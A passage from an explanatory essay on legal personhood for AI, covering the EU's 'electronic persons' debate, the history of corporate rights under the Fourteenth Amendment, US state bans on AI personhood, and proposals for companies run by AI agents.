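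These cases support Schneier's complaint that companies want the benefits of speech without responsibility for it. They give much less support to the idea that personhood lets companies avoid that responsibility. Of these companies, only Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a legal person. Character.AI relied on its users' rights, so a law declaring that chatbots are not persons would not have affected either of its arguments. Schneier proposes treating words that no person chose as a product and holding the company that built the model responsible for them.

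People may accept blaming AI as an excuse even if the law doesn't change. In Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos*, Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, expects a belief in living AI to encourage excuses such as "it's not us, it's the AI".

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they caused. It also wanted compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter in response, calling legal personality for robots inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". They argued that giving robots the legal status of a natural person would grant them human rights that conflicted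 with those of people. They also rejected the model of a company, because a company has people who direct it.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, objected that robot makers take care because they may have to pay for accidents, and that they would lose this incentive if the robot paid instead.

Making each robot a separate legal person with a small fund of its own could protect its manufacturer from liability, as separate companies protected a New York taxi owner in the 1960s. William Carlton held shares in ten companies, each of which owned two cabs and carried only the compulsory minimum of $10,000 in insurance. When one of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian named Walkovszky, he tried to sue Carlton himself. In 1966 the state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. Compulsory insurance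 for robots would help only if it covered the likely damage.

The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. Instead, the EU revised its rules on defective products to cover software, and the new rules apply to products sold from December 2026. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rules like these directly stop companies from using AI as an excuse, and they would still do so if a state later gave some AI systems limited rights.

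### The Fourteenth Amendment and the rights of companies

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue that robot rights would advance the power of capital, as corporate rights have. The history they have in mind begins with the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress wrote to protect freed slaves and the states ratified in 1868. It overturned Dred Scott by making nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. It also barred states from depriving "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or denying "any person" equal protection.

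Railway companies wanted the Fourteenth Amendment's protection against state taxes. In 1882 their lawyer Roscoe Conkling, who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment, told the Supreme Court that the committee had chosen the word "person" partly with companies in mind. He produced an unpublished journal as proof, but historians who have checked it think he misled the court.

The Supreme Court never wrote an opinion weighing his claim. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), it decided a tax dispute on other grounds, but the court reporter added a note saying the chief justice had announced, before hearing the lawyers, that all the judges thought the equal protection clause covered companies. Although such notes are not part of a ruling, the court treated the question as settled within a few years.

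In 1912, Charles Wallace Collins, a lawyer who wanted to repeal the Fourteenth Amendment, published a count of the cases the Supreme Court had decided under it. He found 312 cases on the rights of corporations and only 28 on the rights of Black Americans. Adam Winkler brought the figures back to attention in *We the Corporations* (2018).

The Supreme Court had already done much of the damage to Black Americans' rights under the Fourteenth Amendment before companies gained its protection in 1886, so the dates don't support the claim that companies took a protection meant for freed slaves. In 1876 the court overturned the convictions of white men who had taken part in a massacre of dozens of Black people at Colfax, Louisiana. In 1883 it struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and trains. Both times it reasoned that the amendment restrains states rather than private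 individuals, and that reasoning does not depend on whether companies are persons.

The court decided the railway's tax case on the same day that it ruled for Yick Wo, a Chinese laundry owner in San Francisco whom officials had refused a permit because of his race. The judges were evidently able to protect both a company and an immigrant. Homer Plessy later challenged segregated railway carriages in Louisiana with the cooperation of the railway company, which didn't want to pay for extra carriages, but he lost in 1896.

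In one case, people were harmed because a corporation's rights were too weak. Kentucky prosecuted Berea College for teaching Black and white students together, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1908. It reasoned that a state could limit the powers of a corporation it had created, even if it could not impose the same limits on an individual.

Collins's figures count cases, not victories, and companies could afford to bring cases they were likely to lose. The figures therefore show who had access to lawyers at least as well as they show whom the judges favoured. Corporate cases may still have harmed Black Americans by taking up the court's time and rewarding lawyers who specialised in business, but the figures can't establish that.

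Workers and voters have a stronger case that corporate rights harmed them, though personhood was not always the cause. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck down New York's 60-hour weekly limit for bakery workers. The employer who won, Joseph Lochner, was a human being, and the court relied on the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts. The bakers would have lost even if companies had no rights.

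In 1978 the US Supreme Court let companies spend money on referendum campaigns, reasoning that speech informs the public whoever the speaker is. In 2010 it let them spend without limit on their own advertisements for or against candidates. Character.AI's appeal to its users' right to receive speech is similar to the 1978 reasoning, so an AI company might win new powers this way even if no court ever calls its machine a person.

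The word "person" mattered more in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). A federal statute protects a "person's" exercise of religion, and the court held that "person" here includes companies with few owners. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, therefore did not have to insure its employees for certain contraceptives its owners objected to. The majority thought the employees would be no worse off if the government had insurers pay instead, but the company's right did conflict with the employees' benefit and prevailed over it.

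The history of corporate rights supports Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale in some cases, but not the idea that each right a company gains is a right a human loses. It also partly supports Hoel and Aguirre's fear of a slippery slope. Companies went from equal treatment in taxation to unlimited spending on elections, which would have been hard to predict from a dispute over railway property. But this took more than 120 years, and companies still can't vote or withhold documents on grounds of self-incrimination.

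### Whether "person" loses its force

Campaigners now seek legal personhood for very different things. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), a review of a book by Lisa Siraganian, cites a New Zealand bill to make whales legal persons, a declaration by indigenous tribes that the Colorado River is one, and a measure by Puerto Rico's governor that gives legal personality to zygotes (fertilised eggs). The review describes it as confusing that venture capitalists, environmentalists and opponents of abortion have all chosen the same solution.

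The review warns that the Puerto Rican measure could make criminals of women who miscarry. That could happen only if the word "person" still has a great deal of force, since calling a zygote a person would do no harm if the word had become meaningless. The danger comes from a conflict between rights, as it does when a company's religious objection defeats an employee's claim.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main views of legal personhood. On the orthodox view, a person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, which already includes ships and towns. On the bundle view, personhood is a collection of separate powers and protections, such as being able to own things or being liable for damage. The bundle view makes it easier to see how lawmakers could give a machine one of these and withhold the rest.

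Constitutions and courts already give companies some of the rights that people have and withhold others. Germany's Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic companies only as far as the nature of each right allows, so a company has property rights but no right to human dignity. In 2011 the telephone company AT&T argued that it had a right to "personal privacy" under the US law on public access to government records, because the law defined companies as persons. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, holding that "personal" in its ordinary sense refers to individuals, not companies.

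*The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* says the definition of personhood can change and predicts that AI will challenge it as never before. That may be true, because a chatbot, unlike a ship or a river, can sound like a human being. New Zealand's recognition of the Whanganui River as a legal person is therefore weak evidence that recognising chatbots would be harmless. Kim and McGill's experiments can't settle the question, because participants read nothing about the machine's legal status. Researchers could tell half of a group that a state had made a chatbot a legal person, then ask everyone how strongly they support rights for prisoners or refugees.

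### State laws and bills against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit bans by late 2026. The exact number depends on what counts as a ban. In North Dakota, for example, a 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and the environment, as well as to corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

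| State | Stage | What it does | Reason the sponsor gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | To stop a loose idea of personhood from spreading |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals, the environment and other entities | Personhood should mean being human |
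| Oklahoma | Bill filed for the 2026 session | Would bar personhood for AI | AI is a tool, and companies should not blame it |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person | AI should not be a shield from criminal liability |

Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman thinks supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws used far-fetched examples to create a moral panic. He also finds the laws inconsistent. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, said his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah.

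Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill to prohibit AI personhood, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that he also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, but mostly wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for car crashes or for harm to children who talk to chatbots. In Kentucky, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), Democrat Adrielle Camuel wants to stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges.

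Concern about liability is a reason to deny AI personhood, but it is about who pays for an accident rather than how people regard each other, so it isn't a spillover reason in the full sense. The belief that non-human persons dilute human rights, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds behind the Idaho and Utah laws, is a spillover reason. None of these sponsors argued that owning humanlike machines would make people crueller or less cruel to one another.

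The laws may do less about liability than their supporters hope. Barring personhood prevents a court from doing what Air Canada wanted, which was to hold the AI itself responsible. It does not determine which company must pay, or stop a company from claiming that its chatbot is a service. Maynard's aim would be easier to achieve with a rule like California's.

Idaho and Utah's laws against AI personhood also cover animals and nature, so legislators worried about robots helped close off a legal route to personhood for both. Liebman thinks this matters because treating something as a non-person makes violence against it seem normal. American courts had consistently refused to recognise animals as persons, so the laws changed little for animals in practice, but they would stop a future judge in those states from deciding differently. The laws make no exception for an AI that turns out to be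 able to suffer. A legislature could still repeal the ban, or pass a cruelty law that protects AI without making it a person, as both states already do for animals.

### Companies run by AI agents

A state that refuses to grant AIs legal personhood may still have to deal with a company that an AI runs. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, is exploring something like a single-member limited liability company run entirely by an AI agent. The proposal is not yet law, but Hoel fears it could start the slide towards AI rights in 2027.

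Strictly, the rights would still belong to the company, so the AI would not inherit them as Hoel claims. Similarly, a human chief executive who approves a political advertisement uses the company's right to free speech and gains no new right of her own. But if no human reviews the AI's decisions, the distinction makes little practical difference, because the advertisement runs whether the right belongs to the AI or to the company.

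Existing case law may offer some protection. In *Hobby Lobby* the Supreme Court explained that companies have rights to protect the people who own, run or work for them. A court could use this reasoning to refuse rights to a company with no such people. The reasoning is less helpful if a human owns the company and lets an AI make every decision, since the owner can claim the company's rights as protection for himself. It also wouldn't defeat an argument based on the public's right to hear political speech.

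Idaho's ban does not clearly cover a company operated through AI. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. States also usually recognise companies formed elsewhere, so an AI agent in Delaware might do business in Idaho through a company that Idaho accepts as a person. Ohio legislators proposed a bill in 2025 that would address this more directly by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

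Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, and their decisions to be readable by humans in court. Putting a named person in control would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody was responsible. The role could also become a formality, because some people are already paid to be listed as directors of companies they know nothing about. If Delaware allows AI-run companies, it could make the named person pay when the company's insurance runs out, which would have given Walkovszky someone to sue.
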